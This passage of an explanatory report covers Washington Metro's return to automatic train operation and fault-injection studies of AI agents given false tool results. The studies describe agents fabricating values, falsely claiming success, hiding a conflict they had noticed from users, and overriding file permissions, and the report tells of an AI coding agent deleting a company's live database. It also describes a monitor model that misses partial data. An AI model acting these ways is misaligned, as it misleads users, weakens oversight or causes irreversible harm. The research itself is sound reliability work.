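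The next attempt began with the doors, which WMATA had stopped opening automatically in 2008 because electromagnetic interference sometimes opened them on the wrong side. It restored automatic doors on the Red Line in January 2021, then turned them off again after an audit by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the independent regulator, found that nobody had done a hazard analysis. Greater Greater Washington's *Metro takes one step back from automation (again)* reports that the audit also found that the engineers responsible for train control had not been involved, and that staff had skipped two relevant tests in late 2020. WMATA had also been testing ATO, training drivers and adjusting trackside equipment without following its own safety certification process. It had hoped to restart ATO as early as 2022, but now had to do the certification properly first.

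Automatic doors returned to the Red Line in December 2023 and to the other lines in July 2024. WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024) reports that by September 2024 WMATA had replaced the generation of track circuits that failed at Fort Totten and changed its maintenance to follow the manufacturers' procedures. It had also adjusted the marker coils, trackside devices that an automatic train uses to locate itself as it approaches a platform. Railway Gazette adds that controllers received tools for spotting problems with train detection.

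Drivers took a two-day course. They spent the first day in a classroom, working through situations such as bad weather and switching between automatic and manual mode. On the second day they spent four hours in a simulator and had to score 100 percent to qualify.

### Trains that stopped in the wrong place

WMSC agreed on 9 December 2024, and the Red Line returned to ATO six days later. Trains soon began to overrun stations, stopping beyond the marker at the end of the platform. Most Washington trains have eight cars and the platforms are eight cars long, so there is no room for error. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives counts of the overruns.

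| Period | Overruns in ATO, Red Line | Overruns in manual mode, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

WMATA could easily have missed this in its tests before the restart, which covered just over 3,500 station stops. In the first 16 weeks of service, 212 of 674,249 automatic stops were overruns, or about one in 3,180. At that rate, 3,500 stops would include about one overrun on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none.

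WMATA first suspected two buttons in the cab, "ATO Stop" and "Cancel Station Stop". On 31 December it told drivers not to press Cancel Station Stop at all, and to press ATO Stop only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was still going too fast near the end of its approach. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) describes how an inspector visited a training class unannounced to check that instructors were teaching the new rule. WMATA later began disconnecting the Cancel button, which is a stronger remedy because it does not depend on drivers remembering the rule.

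An upstream failure caused the 46 overruns at Judiciary Square. Cars of the newest type, the 7000 series, were falsely detecting a marker coil. The false signal affected only ATO, and ATP still kept the trains apart.

### The regulator says no

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority planned to extend automatic train operation to the Green Line on 13 April 2025, but the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission refused to approve it. Paul Smith, the commission's director of systems engineering, told commissioners that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", as quoted in WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. There had been about 220 overruns on the Red Line in under four months, compared with 144 on the whole of Metrorail in 2023.

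WMATA thought the regulator was exaggerating the danger. It pointed out that 99.97 percent of automatic stops had been correct, that two comparable railways achieved 99.98 percent, and that neither of those railways counted an overrun as a safety event. It also argued that the rules protecting track workers were the same whether trains were driven manually or automatically.

WMSC was worried that a train running past the platform could hit track workers or equipment. In an emergency, passengers might also be unable to get out onto the platform, and police might be unable to board. The comparison with the other two railways is weaker than it looks, because their platforms were two cars longer than their longest trains. Their trains could often still open the doors after an overrun, whereas in Washington the train had to carry on to the next station.

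According to WMSC's *Minutes* (2025), the regulator required WMATA to show that it was disabling the Cancel button, updating the 7000-series software, protecting track workers and preparing to check that staff followed the rules. WMATA also had to set up a permanent committee on ATO and produce a detailed analysis of the overruns. WMSC agreed to ATO on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, and ATO started there three days later.

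Those two lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 for the Red Line over the same initial period, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The comparison is rough because the lines differ in length and traffic, but Smith partly credited lessons from the Red Line for the lower number.

On 12 June WMSC agreed to ATO on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, subject to six conditions:

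- finishing an antenna adjustment on the 7000-series cars
- disabling their Cancel button
- continuing to analyse overruns and record their causes and remedies
- checking that staff followed the rules, and reporting the results
- producing a technical analysis based on at least 180 days of ATO on all lines at once
- revising the training if investigations of overruns exposed gaps.

The 180-day condition is useful because it requires evidence that only normal service can supply. The regulator also kept checking after each approval. For WMSC's *ATO Inspection Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line* (2025), inspectors rode trains a week after the Green and Yellow lines restarted automatic operation. Yellow Line trains were running automatically and Blue Line trains manually on track the two lines share, as the rules then required. Permission covered a particular line and a qualified driver, rather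 than the technology in general, much as a company might let an AI agent handle one type of task before another.

### When the driver takes over

Metrorail's ATO corresponds to GOA2, in which a driver stays in the cab and remains responsible for safety. Drivers switch to manual mode in bad weather, when rails may be slippery, when workers are on the track, and during single-tracking, when trains in both directions share one track. WMATA's 2024 plan also had drivers use manual mode when entering pocket tracks, where trains wait or turn back, and in other abnormal conditions. A draft of the plan described in WMSC (2024) also kept trains in manual mode in rail yards and outside passenger service.

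In all these situations, a normal speed command and braking distance may not be enough. Near a work zone, the driver has to contact a controller before switching to manual, and needs permission to resume ATO at the next station beyond the zone.

On 25 August 2025 a track circuit failed at Shaw-Howard University station, and trains used the other track for 39 minutes. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) found that all five trains checked had switched to manual mode before they entered the section. Five trains are a small sample, but the inspector confirmed the mode from recorded operating data instead of relying on the drivers' word.

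### Results in Washington up to 2026

WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reports that the average passenger's trip fell from 25 minutes to 23.5 and that punctuality improved by 2.6 percent. Operating cost per mile fell 6.6 percent, from $13.25 to $12.38. Not all of the improvement came from ATO, because WMATA also raised top speeds, to 75 mph in places, and automated the doors. Before the restart, it estimated that the three changes together would save 7.4 minutes on an end-to-end Red Line journey, with higher speeds accounting for 2.2 minutes of that.

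No train in ATO passed a red signal in the first year of systemwide use. This is a gain, but most such errors happen where ATO does not run. Seven of the 11 trains that passed a red signal in 2025 were in yards, according to WMSC (2026), and nine more cases occurred in the first few months of 2026.

Overruns remain common, though the published counts conflict. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) gives 580 for June 2025, against 13 in June 2024. Three months later, WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) gave 538 for January to October 2025, against 111 in the same months of 2024. The two 2025 figures cannot both be right if they count the same events, but both reports show a steep rise. WMATA's more recent average is 7.5 overruns a day. With about 1.15 million station stops a month, that is roughly one overrun in every 5,000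 stops, close to the rate at the railways WMATA had used for comparison.

The remaining causes vary from station to station, so repairs are slow. At Arlington Cemetery, engineers lowered the approach speed from 65 to 50 mph. Braking distance is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

for speed *v* and braking rate *a*, so the lower speed shortens it by about 41 percent, at the cost of a slightly longer trip. The crew had planned to work from 2 am to 6 am, but the control centre gave them only from 2:30 to 5. Changing one speed limit at one platform took a night, a team at the station and more staff at the stations on either side.

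The 7000-series cars needed new software. On a test run in November 2025, a train calculated a distance to its stopping point that exceeded the permitted tolerance, so it displayed an error and stopped. After the driver pressed a restart button, it entered the station at about 5 mph. Stopping on an implausible input is safe but causes delay. On the return trip, the train stopped short of the correct marker at the same station. By June 2026 the new software was helping, but commissioners did not expect it to prevent every overrun, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026).

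### Paris: driverless trains among driven ones

Paris went further than Washington by running trains without drivers (GOA4). RATP, which runs the metro, converted Line 1 between 2007 and 2012. The line dates from 1900 and is one of the busiest in the city.

Platform doors came first, because an unattended train has no driver to brake for a person on the track. Crews strengthened the platform edges and installed the doors mostly at night, in the few hours without trains. Until the new trains arrived, drivers had to line up the old ones with the doors.

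The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011 and shared the line with driven trains until December 2012. Mixed running let RATP add driverless trains gradually and keep the service going if the new trains had problems. It also made the transition harder to engineer, because the signalling had to keep two kinds of train apart. The Singapore collision shows how dangerous an unexpected interaction between old and new equipment can be.

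RATP then repeated the method on Line 4, where driverless trains started in September 2022 and replaced the last driven ones in December 2023. Automating Line 1 cost about €600 million including new trains, and automating Line 4 cost close to €500 million. On both lines, the shortest interval between trains fell from 105 seconds to 85, raising the theoretical maximum from 34 trains an hour to 42. During the long strike of December 2019, Line 1 kept running while most of the metro was shut.

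Unions had reason to resist such a change, and RATP moved the affected drivers to other lines and jobs. The conversions were also linked, because Line 1's old trains went to Line 4, and Line 4's later went to Line 6. This saved money, but a delay on one line could hold up the next.

### New York: a subway that never closes

New York's subway runs all night, so crews have no regular closed hours to work in. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) therefore started with two lines that run largely separately from the rest. It signed the contract for the Canarsie line (the L train) in 1999 and brought CBTC into use there in stages between 2006 and 2009. It signed a $343 million contract for the Flushing line (the 7 train) in 2010. That work was due to finish in 2016 but took until November 2018.

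CBTC also has to work with the interlockings, the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes over points. Many interlockings in New York were decades old and relied on relays that a modern computer could not easily control. Engineers had to replace or adapt these interlockings before trains could use the new system, and they had to test each change separately on track still carrying passengers.

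Every train needs CBTC equipment too. The Flushing fleet consisted of 126 new cars and 380 converted ones, and the MTA had to keep enough trains in service while others were being fitted out. The next line, Queens Boulevard, was harder because several services share it and continue onto other lines, so the MTA had to equip a fleet that ran across much of the city.

As long as some trains, including work trains, lack the equipment, the line needs another way to detect them. Canarsie and Flushing therefore kept track circuits and some conventional signals as a fallback. These also help when the radio system fails, but the MTA has to pay for and maintain two systems. Later projects use axle counters, which count wheels in and out of a section, and fewer trackside signals. This simplifies the railway but leaves fewer options if CBTC fails. The Hong Kong collision showed that staff have to test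 a fallback as carefully as the main system, so keeping one does not automatically make a line safer.

The MTA has become more willing to close track. In the summer of 2024 it shut parts of the Crosstown line, served by the G, for weeks at a time to install CBTC. Passengers had to use buses, but crews could work long shifts without packing up each morning.

That same summer, New York State's governor paused a planned toll on drivers entering Manhattan, which was to fund much of the MTA's investment. The MTA postponed signalling work on several lines, including those used by the A and C trains. The delay produced no safety evidence. The toll began in January 2025, and the MTA's plan for 2025 to 2029 includes about $5.4 billion for signalling on roughly 75 miles of track.

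### Which delays were worth it

In Washington, WMSC's refusal delayed the restart on the Green Line by 40 days and on the last three lines by two weeks, compared with WMATA's April 2025 plan. In exchange, the regulator got firm commitments on the causes of overruns before many more trains ran automatically. The six years before the partial restart of 2015 were also useful, because crews were removing the equipment that had failed.

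The delay after 2017 is much harder to justify. WMATA had expected to have every line back in ATO by then, and its 2021 attempt stalled because it had skipped steps in its own process. WMATA later estimated that ATO at higher speeds would save about $7 million a year. At that rate, the savings over the seven and a half years from late 2017 to June 2025 would be roughly $50 million, although costs and timetables changed during that time.

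Manual driving also had risks, and a regulator that counts only the hazards of automation will approve it too late. Before automatic driving resumed, WMATA reported increases in trains passing red signals and in doors opening on the wrong side. In response, it taught drivers to point at signals and say aloud what they were about to do. Greater Greater Washington's *Automatic trains will return to the Red Line* reports that drivers of eight-car trains had sometimes stopped at the marker for six-car trains and opened the doors with the last car still in the tunnel.

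The Greater Washington Board of Trade's *Letter to WMATA and WMSC Boards Urging Dispute Resolution Process* cited the long delay in arguing for a formal process to settle disputes over proven safety technology. A deadline for decisions could help, but it would not have supplied the hazard analysis missing in 2021. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the Associated Press that trains on fixed rails should be much easier to automate than cars. That is a good argument for building new lines without drivers, as Honolulu has done, but on an old line most of the work is replacing equipment and proving that the old and new parts are safe together.

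In April 2026, WMATA's board backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion to install CBTC and platform barriers on the Red Line, which could allow trains without staff on board as early as 2033. The existing system has more than 3,500 track circuits, according to WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* (2026). WMATA expects CBTC itself to cause few regulatory problems, but it expects the platform doors to determine how quickly federal reviews proceed (WMATA, 2026). The plan also depends on federal money, and the union opposes it, according to Washingtonian's *DC’s Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains*.

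## Experiments on AI agents given faulty tool results

Researchers working on AI agents can create false data deliberately, whereas railway investigators usually study it after an accident or a near miss. In fault injection, researchers put software between an agent and its tools to change or block selected results, then record what the agent does next. Because they know which results are false, they can measure how often an agent notices and how often it passes the error on to the user.

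In *Tools Fail* (2024), an early example, Sun and colleagues gave models a broken calculator, and the models often accepted its wrong answers. Those models judged one result at a time. Most experiments in 2026 used longer tasks, in which the false result arrived in the middle of other work.

### One faulty tool call, step by step

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes an agent that had to report a company's total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750, but the tool returned only half of the rows and the agent reported $32,000. The table below reconstructs the error with invented row values that add up to the two totals.

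| Step | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's request | All rows of the revenue table | All rows of the revenue table |
| Tool's result | 12,000; 9,000; 11,000; 6,000; 5,750; 5,000 | 12,000; 9,000; 11,000 |
| Error message | None | None |
| Agent's sum | 48,750 | 32,000 |
| Answer to the user | Total revenue is 48,750 | Total revenue is 32,000 |

The agent added correctly, and every number it used was genuine, but it mistakenly treated three rows as the whole table. Nothing in the result marked it as incomplete, so the agent could have found the fault only with other information, such as a separate count of the rows. The user had even less information, having received only a single plausible figure.

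### How often agents notice a fault

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of how well models call tools. The tasks run in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading account. The six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. One model in each pair was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a separate thinking phase before answering.

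Each of the 1,920 runs had one planned fault or none. Three kinds of fault were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the request. In the fourth kind, a silent fault, the tool returned a result of the right type but with a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, an item missing from a list, or a wrong value in a field. Later calls worked normally.

Another AI model then read the tool's result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. On 92 runs that Kraishan also coded by hand, the model's judgments matched Kraishan's 86 percent of the time.

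| Tool result | Treated as a problem | Difference from normal results |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% | 64.5 points |
| Silent fault | 58.8% | 32.0 points |
| Normal result | 26.8% | – |

The last row is needed to interpret the other two. Agents appeared to report a problem in about a quarter of the cases where the tool had worked properly, so some of their apparent detections of silent faults would have happened without any fault. Suppose these spurious reports occur at the same rate *b* whether or not there is a fault. If agents treat a share *p* of faulty results as problems, the share they really detect is

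*d* = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This gives about 88 percent for explicit errors and 44 percent for silent faults. The correction is rough, partly because Kraishan measured the baseline at the midpoint of a run, whereas most silent faults came earlier. But it suggests that agents noticed fewer than half of the silent faults, although the raw figure is almost 59 percent.

The three explicit faults had almost identical detection rates, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent, even though they required different responses. An agent can recognise each of them by reading the error message. To recognise a wrong value, it has to compare the result with something it knows, for example that a fuel level cannot exceed the tank's capacity.

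Kraishan also compared the final state of each environment with the state the same model left after a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time, because the models do not act the same way on every attempt. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults into scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping tasks, and likewise found that results from a single attempt overestimate reliability by 20 to 40 percent.

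After a silent fault, the match was 60.4 percent, barely below normal. This is only limited reassurance, because the fault changed what the agent read but not the stored data, so an agent could tell a customer the wrong balance and still leave every record correct.

The study has other limits. The two Claude models account for half of the runs, so the averages depend heavily on them. The environments were simulated, and an agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as not having noticed.

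### What agents do with incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* evaluated the agents' answers instead of their comments. The agents used a real file system, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell. The experiment covered nine kinds of fault and 30 tasks, each with another route to the correct answer. Four models completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the agents, compared the agents' answers with the known correct ones.

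Each answer counted as a correct recovery if it gave the right result, a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, or an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabrication | Correct recovery | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
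| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A company that compared only their success rates would miss this difference, which matters more if nobody checks the answers.

The kind of fault had a larger effect on fabrication than the choice of model. When a tool returned partial data, as in the worked example, 38.3 percent of runs ended in fabrication. When a tool refused access to a file, 15.3 percent ended in fabrication and 78.1 percent in honest failure. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because in many of those runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing. If all the fabrications came from runs where the fault changed the data, the rate in those runs was about 56 percent.

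Another experiment kept the task, tool and timing the same and varied only what the faulty tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8 percent after an empty result and 16.0 percent after a refusal. This is good evidence that the misleading content itself causes many of the fabrications.

Agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call fabricated answers less often, even though the retries used up their limited steps. Those that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. When the data was partial or malformed, agents rarely repeated the call and based their answers on the first result.

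Recovery from permission faults is also not always desirable. The main experiment stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's correct recovery on those faults rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. Recovering this way counts as success in the test, but a company that had locked a file on purpose would not want an agent to unlock it.

### A second model as monitor

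The same study added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed each further step and could send the agent a correction. It also checked the final answer, mostly with ordinary code that looked for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculated totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. The model judged only whether the answer addressed the question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

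The researchers first asked the monitor directly whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so they moved most of the work into code.

With the final version, correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent across the four models and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to agents that averaged 11 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

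The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of those 324 runs it never intervened, because it began reviewing steps only after a visible error. Its recalculation could not reveal the missing data either, because the three rows in the worked example do add up to 32,000. The monitor read the same incomplete result as the agent, so it was not an independent channel. The signallers' screen on the Cambrian line had a similar weakness.

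### When a tool contradicts a correct answer

An agent that accepts a false result may have no way of knowing that it is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked each model the same questions without a tool, to see which ones it could answer correctly on its own. They tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with three tools.

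The first tool was a web search for answering factual questions. The researchers rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second was a sub-agent, another AI model that summarised documents for the main agent. The researchers replaced one of the main claims in each summary with a false one. The third was a code executor for arithmetic, which multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

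The study uses two main measures:

- The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent used the false content in its final answer, out of those in which a tool returned it.
- The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts.

The averages across the 14 models were as follows.

| Measure | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
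|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of excessive trust, since a high adoption rate partly reflects models using tools for things they do not know. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered search results.

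Agents rejected some false results, especially implausible ones. They adopted 12.6 percent of unrelated search answers, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. With the code executor, they adopted 56.3 percent of wrong numbers that had the right sign, but only 14.7 percent of those with the wrong sign.

Some agents noticed a problem and still gave the false answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B adopted 355 wrong results from the code executor. Its written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these runs and the correct value in 259, but none of the final answers warned the user. The prompt may have contributed, because it told agents to use the tool to solve the problem and to end with a single number. Across all the models, warnings appeared in 4.2 percent of the final answers that used false results from the search or the code executor.

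The search experiment was also harsher than most real failures. Every search that an agent made could return the same wrong answer, with the correct one removed, so searching again did not provide an independent check. The agent could reject the wrong answer only by trusting its own memory over several sources that agreed, which is often a bad policy for a question about a current office-holder. The faulty code executor was a fairer test. It distorted every number by the same factor, so an agent could have exposed the fault by running a calculation with a known answer, such as 1 + 1.

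### Results for newer models

Most of the models above are small or were no longer among the strongest by late 2026, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9 to 59.3 percent and override rates from 33.3 to 40.0 percent, all lower than the averages for the 14 models. Each model answered each question only once with the altered results, so the differences among the four are weak evidence that the models differ.

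*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a benchmark called ToolMaze. The benchmark has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, many of which have substitutes. A fault may be explicit or silent, and may disappear on a second attempt or persist. Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, agents recovered from only about 28 percent of silent faults that a retry would have fixed, compared with 81 percent of explicit ones. When faults persisted, agents recovered from about 18 percent of the silent ones and about 38 percent of the explicit ones.

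*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, alongside seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. In one type of fault, the tool failed to apply one of the conditions, so the count it returned was too high. The response looked normal, and repeating the request returned the same wrong number. The three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 70.2 percent of runs with such a fault, only slightly less often than the open-weight models, at 74.0 percent.

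Faults like this also occur outside the laboratory. In the same study, 15 public research databases received slightly wrong requests, and 10 of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count without a warning. One count was 691 times too large.

| Study | Models tested as agents | Result with silent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 (two versions), DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Qwen3 (two versions) | Treated 58.8% as problems |
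| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data |
| Yang and colleagues, main test | 14 models, mostly small or open-weight | Adopted 35.5% to 68.0%, depending on the tool |
| Yang and colleagues, extra search test | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 | Adopted 48.9% to 59.3% |
| Zhu, Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six open-weight models | Recovered from about 28% (temporary) and 18% (persistent) |
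| *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, seven open-weight models | Gave wrong counts in 70.2% and 74.0% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. None covers the strongest models released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

### Why some prompts help and others do not

The studies' results seem to conflict on whether instructions make agents more careful. Kraishan told the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for silent faults was essentially unchanged, going from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. But on ToolMaze, a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with temporary silent faults from 6.75 to 43.25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved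 from 5.75 to 27.75 percent.

Part of the explanation is how visible the fault was. Zhu, Ma and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example of a silent failure. An agent told to look for errors can recognise this as impossible, but a count that is merely too high has no such obvious sign of error. *SSCBench* (2026) also points out that later tool calls may contradict the false value in time, too late, or never, even when the injected fault is the same. In ToolMaze, the agent could also clear a temporary fault by trying again.

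Instructions also help agents report failures honestly more than they help agents detect them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a prompt telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication from 15 to 6 percent when agents were refused a file. The prompt did not reduce fabrication when agents received partial data (38 percent without it, 40 percent with it), because they did not know that anything was missing. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models tasks in which a required tool had already failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8 percent of responses. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3 percent, and a stricter policy that tied claims to the available evidence reduced it to 0.8 percent.

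The catalogue experiment with silent faults gives the clearest comparison because it separated evidence of a fault from permission to give no answer. The harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, checked each count by sending extra queries whose results had to add up. The researchers then tested the seven open-weight models with different ways of using a failed check.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
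|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| A general caution and permission to say "cannot be determined" | 73.3% |
| A warning that the result had failed the test | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No value, because the harness withheld it | 1.7% |

A warning alone changed little, although the agents reported less confidence and mentioned the warning in 40 percent of their wrong answers. Permission alone also changed little. Combining the two worked well on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models. Withholding the value was much more consistent. None of the seven models gave more than 4 percent wrong answers, and the share for the GPT-5.6 models fell to 0.5 percent.

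The disadvantage is that the agent answers fewer questions. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, the full method would answer 67 percent of the tasks, and 3.3 percent of its answers would be wrong. Without the method, about a quarter of the answers would be wrong. The method is worth using where a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay, although, as on a railway, every stop creates work for someone else.

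Prompting an agent to check tool results can also make it less accurate when those results are correct. When Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with what they already knew, average adoption of false answers fell from 75.4 to 67.6 percent, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Telling them to make a different follow-up check when something conflicted reduced adoption less, to 70.0 percent, but did not reduce accuracy. This instruction might work better where the follow-up check uses a source that the fault has not affected.

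### More reasoning and larger models

Kraishan found that reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. Other results favour reasoning. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, stopping agents from writing out their reasoning before acting raised fabrication from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, although correct recovery stayed the same. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 57.7 percent of plausible false search answers, against 75.7 percent for the ordinary version.

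Kraishan compared some reasoning with more reasoning, since even the ordinary models could write comments between tool calls, whereas the fabrication study removed written reasoning altogether. Kraishan's measure also depended on what the agent said after the faulty result. Yang and colleagues found that a model can identify a conflict in its reasoning without mentioning it to the user, and Kraishan's method could count this as a failure to notice. That may explain part of the gap, but it does not show that the reasoning models were more careful than they appeared, since they did not recover more often.

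On balance, some reasoning seems to protect against false data, but reasoning models are not reliably safer than ordinary ones. More complex agents are not necessarily safer either. ReliabilityBench found that simpler designs performed better under stress than complex ones.

Among the six open-weight models tested on ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.85-point gain in success on tasks without faults, but only a 4.88-point gain in recovery from faults. Six models from different developers are a small sample for establishing a trend. Still, the high error rates of the GPT-5.6 models in the catalogue test suggest that general progress had not removed the problem by the time they were tested.

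### Training agents on faults

The most impressive training result is in *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on more than 50,000 examples of agents responding correctly after a tool failed. One model, Gemma-3 12B, recovered from 89.68 percent of failures, up from 23.75 percent before training. Some of this improvement came from a collection of more than 55 known failures, in which the system looked up the most similar case during a task and followed the recommended response. Without the collection, the recovery rate was 61.4 percent.

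The later experiments by Yang and colleagues were much less successful. They tried four main training methods on three models with the web search tool. At best, training reduced the adoption of false answers by a few percentage points without clearly reducing accuracy. Some methods increased adoption. For example, GPT-OSS-20B adopted false answers in 68.8 percent of runs before training and in 78.6 percent after training that included examples of agents resisting false results.

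The two studies trained agents for different problems. PALADIN's collection consists largely of explicit errors, such as a missing page or an overloaded server, and each has a standard response that a model can learn. A false search result gives no sign of an error, so an agent has to learn when to doubt a result that looks normal. Yang and colleagues also used far less training data. The recipe that raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate included only 64 examples of resisting a false result. Training on more examples of silent faults might therefore still work.

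GPT-5 wrote PALADIN's training examples, simulated the tools in its tests and graded the results. A model trained on recovery examples written by GPT-5 may score higher in these tests than it would if it used real tools and were graded against known answers.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) describes broader training, with six explicit faults and three silent ones (partial data, out-of-date values and factual errors). In some training tasks every route to the answer is blocked, and the agent should learn to refer the problem to someone else. The evaluation leaves out those tasks because its benchmarks give no credit for recognising that a task cannot be completed.

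## Automation in old business systems: Knight Capital, 2012, and an AI agent, 2026

Researchers who test AI agents plant false tool results, but in an old company system, data can mislead an agent during normal operation. Old functions can also still run long after people have forgotten them. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after trading code it had stopped using nine years earlier began sending orders again. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. In both cases, an old function still ran when other software called it, but lacked the safeguard that would have limited the damage.

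### What an agent meets in an old company system

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) is a case study of moving two modules of a company's old business software to newer technology. It lists the usual problems of legacy systems: few people still know the original programming language, and the documentation is missing or outdated.

An agent normally reaches such a system through interfaces that other programs were already using. Many companies connect agents to these interfaces with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. *DADL* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers, which found that 92 percent of their tools were bare wrappers, meaning that they pass the agent's request to an existing interface and return the answer more or less unchanged. If the old interface does not report how old a figure is, the answer the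 agent receives will not include that information.

The age of data matters because many old systems collect the day's transactions and post them to the main ledger in a single batch at night, so during the day the ledger is correct only as of the night before. Companies also copy data to a second database so that reports and searches do not slow down the main one. If the copying stops, the second database keeps returning old data, much as the signalling at Wenzhou probably did.

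In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data to generate automatic price quotes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Staff had used the data for a disaster recovery exercise over the weekend, and the desk was still using it on Monday morning. Knight had no way of testing whether its systems were relying on stale data.

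A field's meaning can also change. Adding a new field to an old database is slow and risky, so staff put new information into one they no longer need. Labels go out of date too. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes values in one of Meta's data pipelines that are labelled "deprecated", which normally means nobody should use them any more. But engineers must never delete these values, because the software still needs them to store and exchange data.

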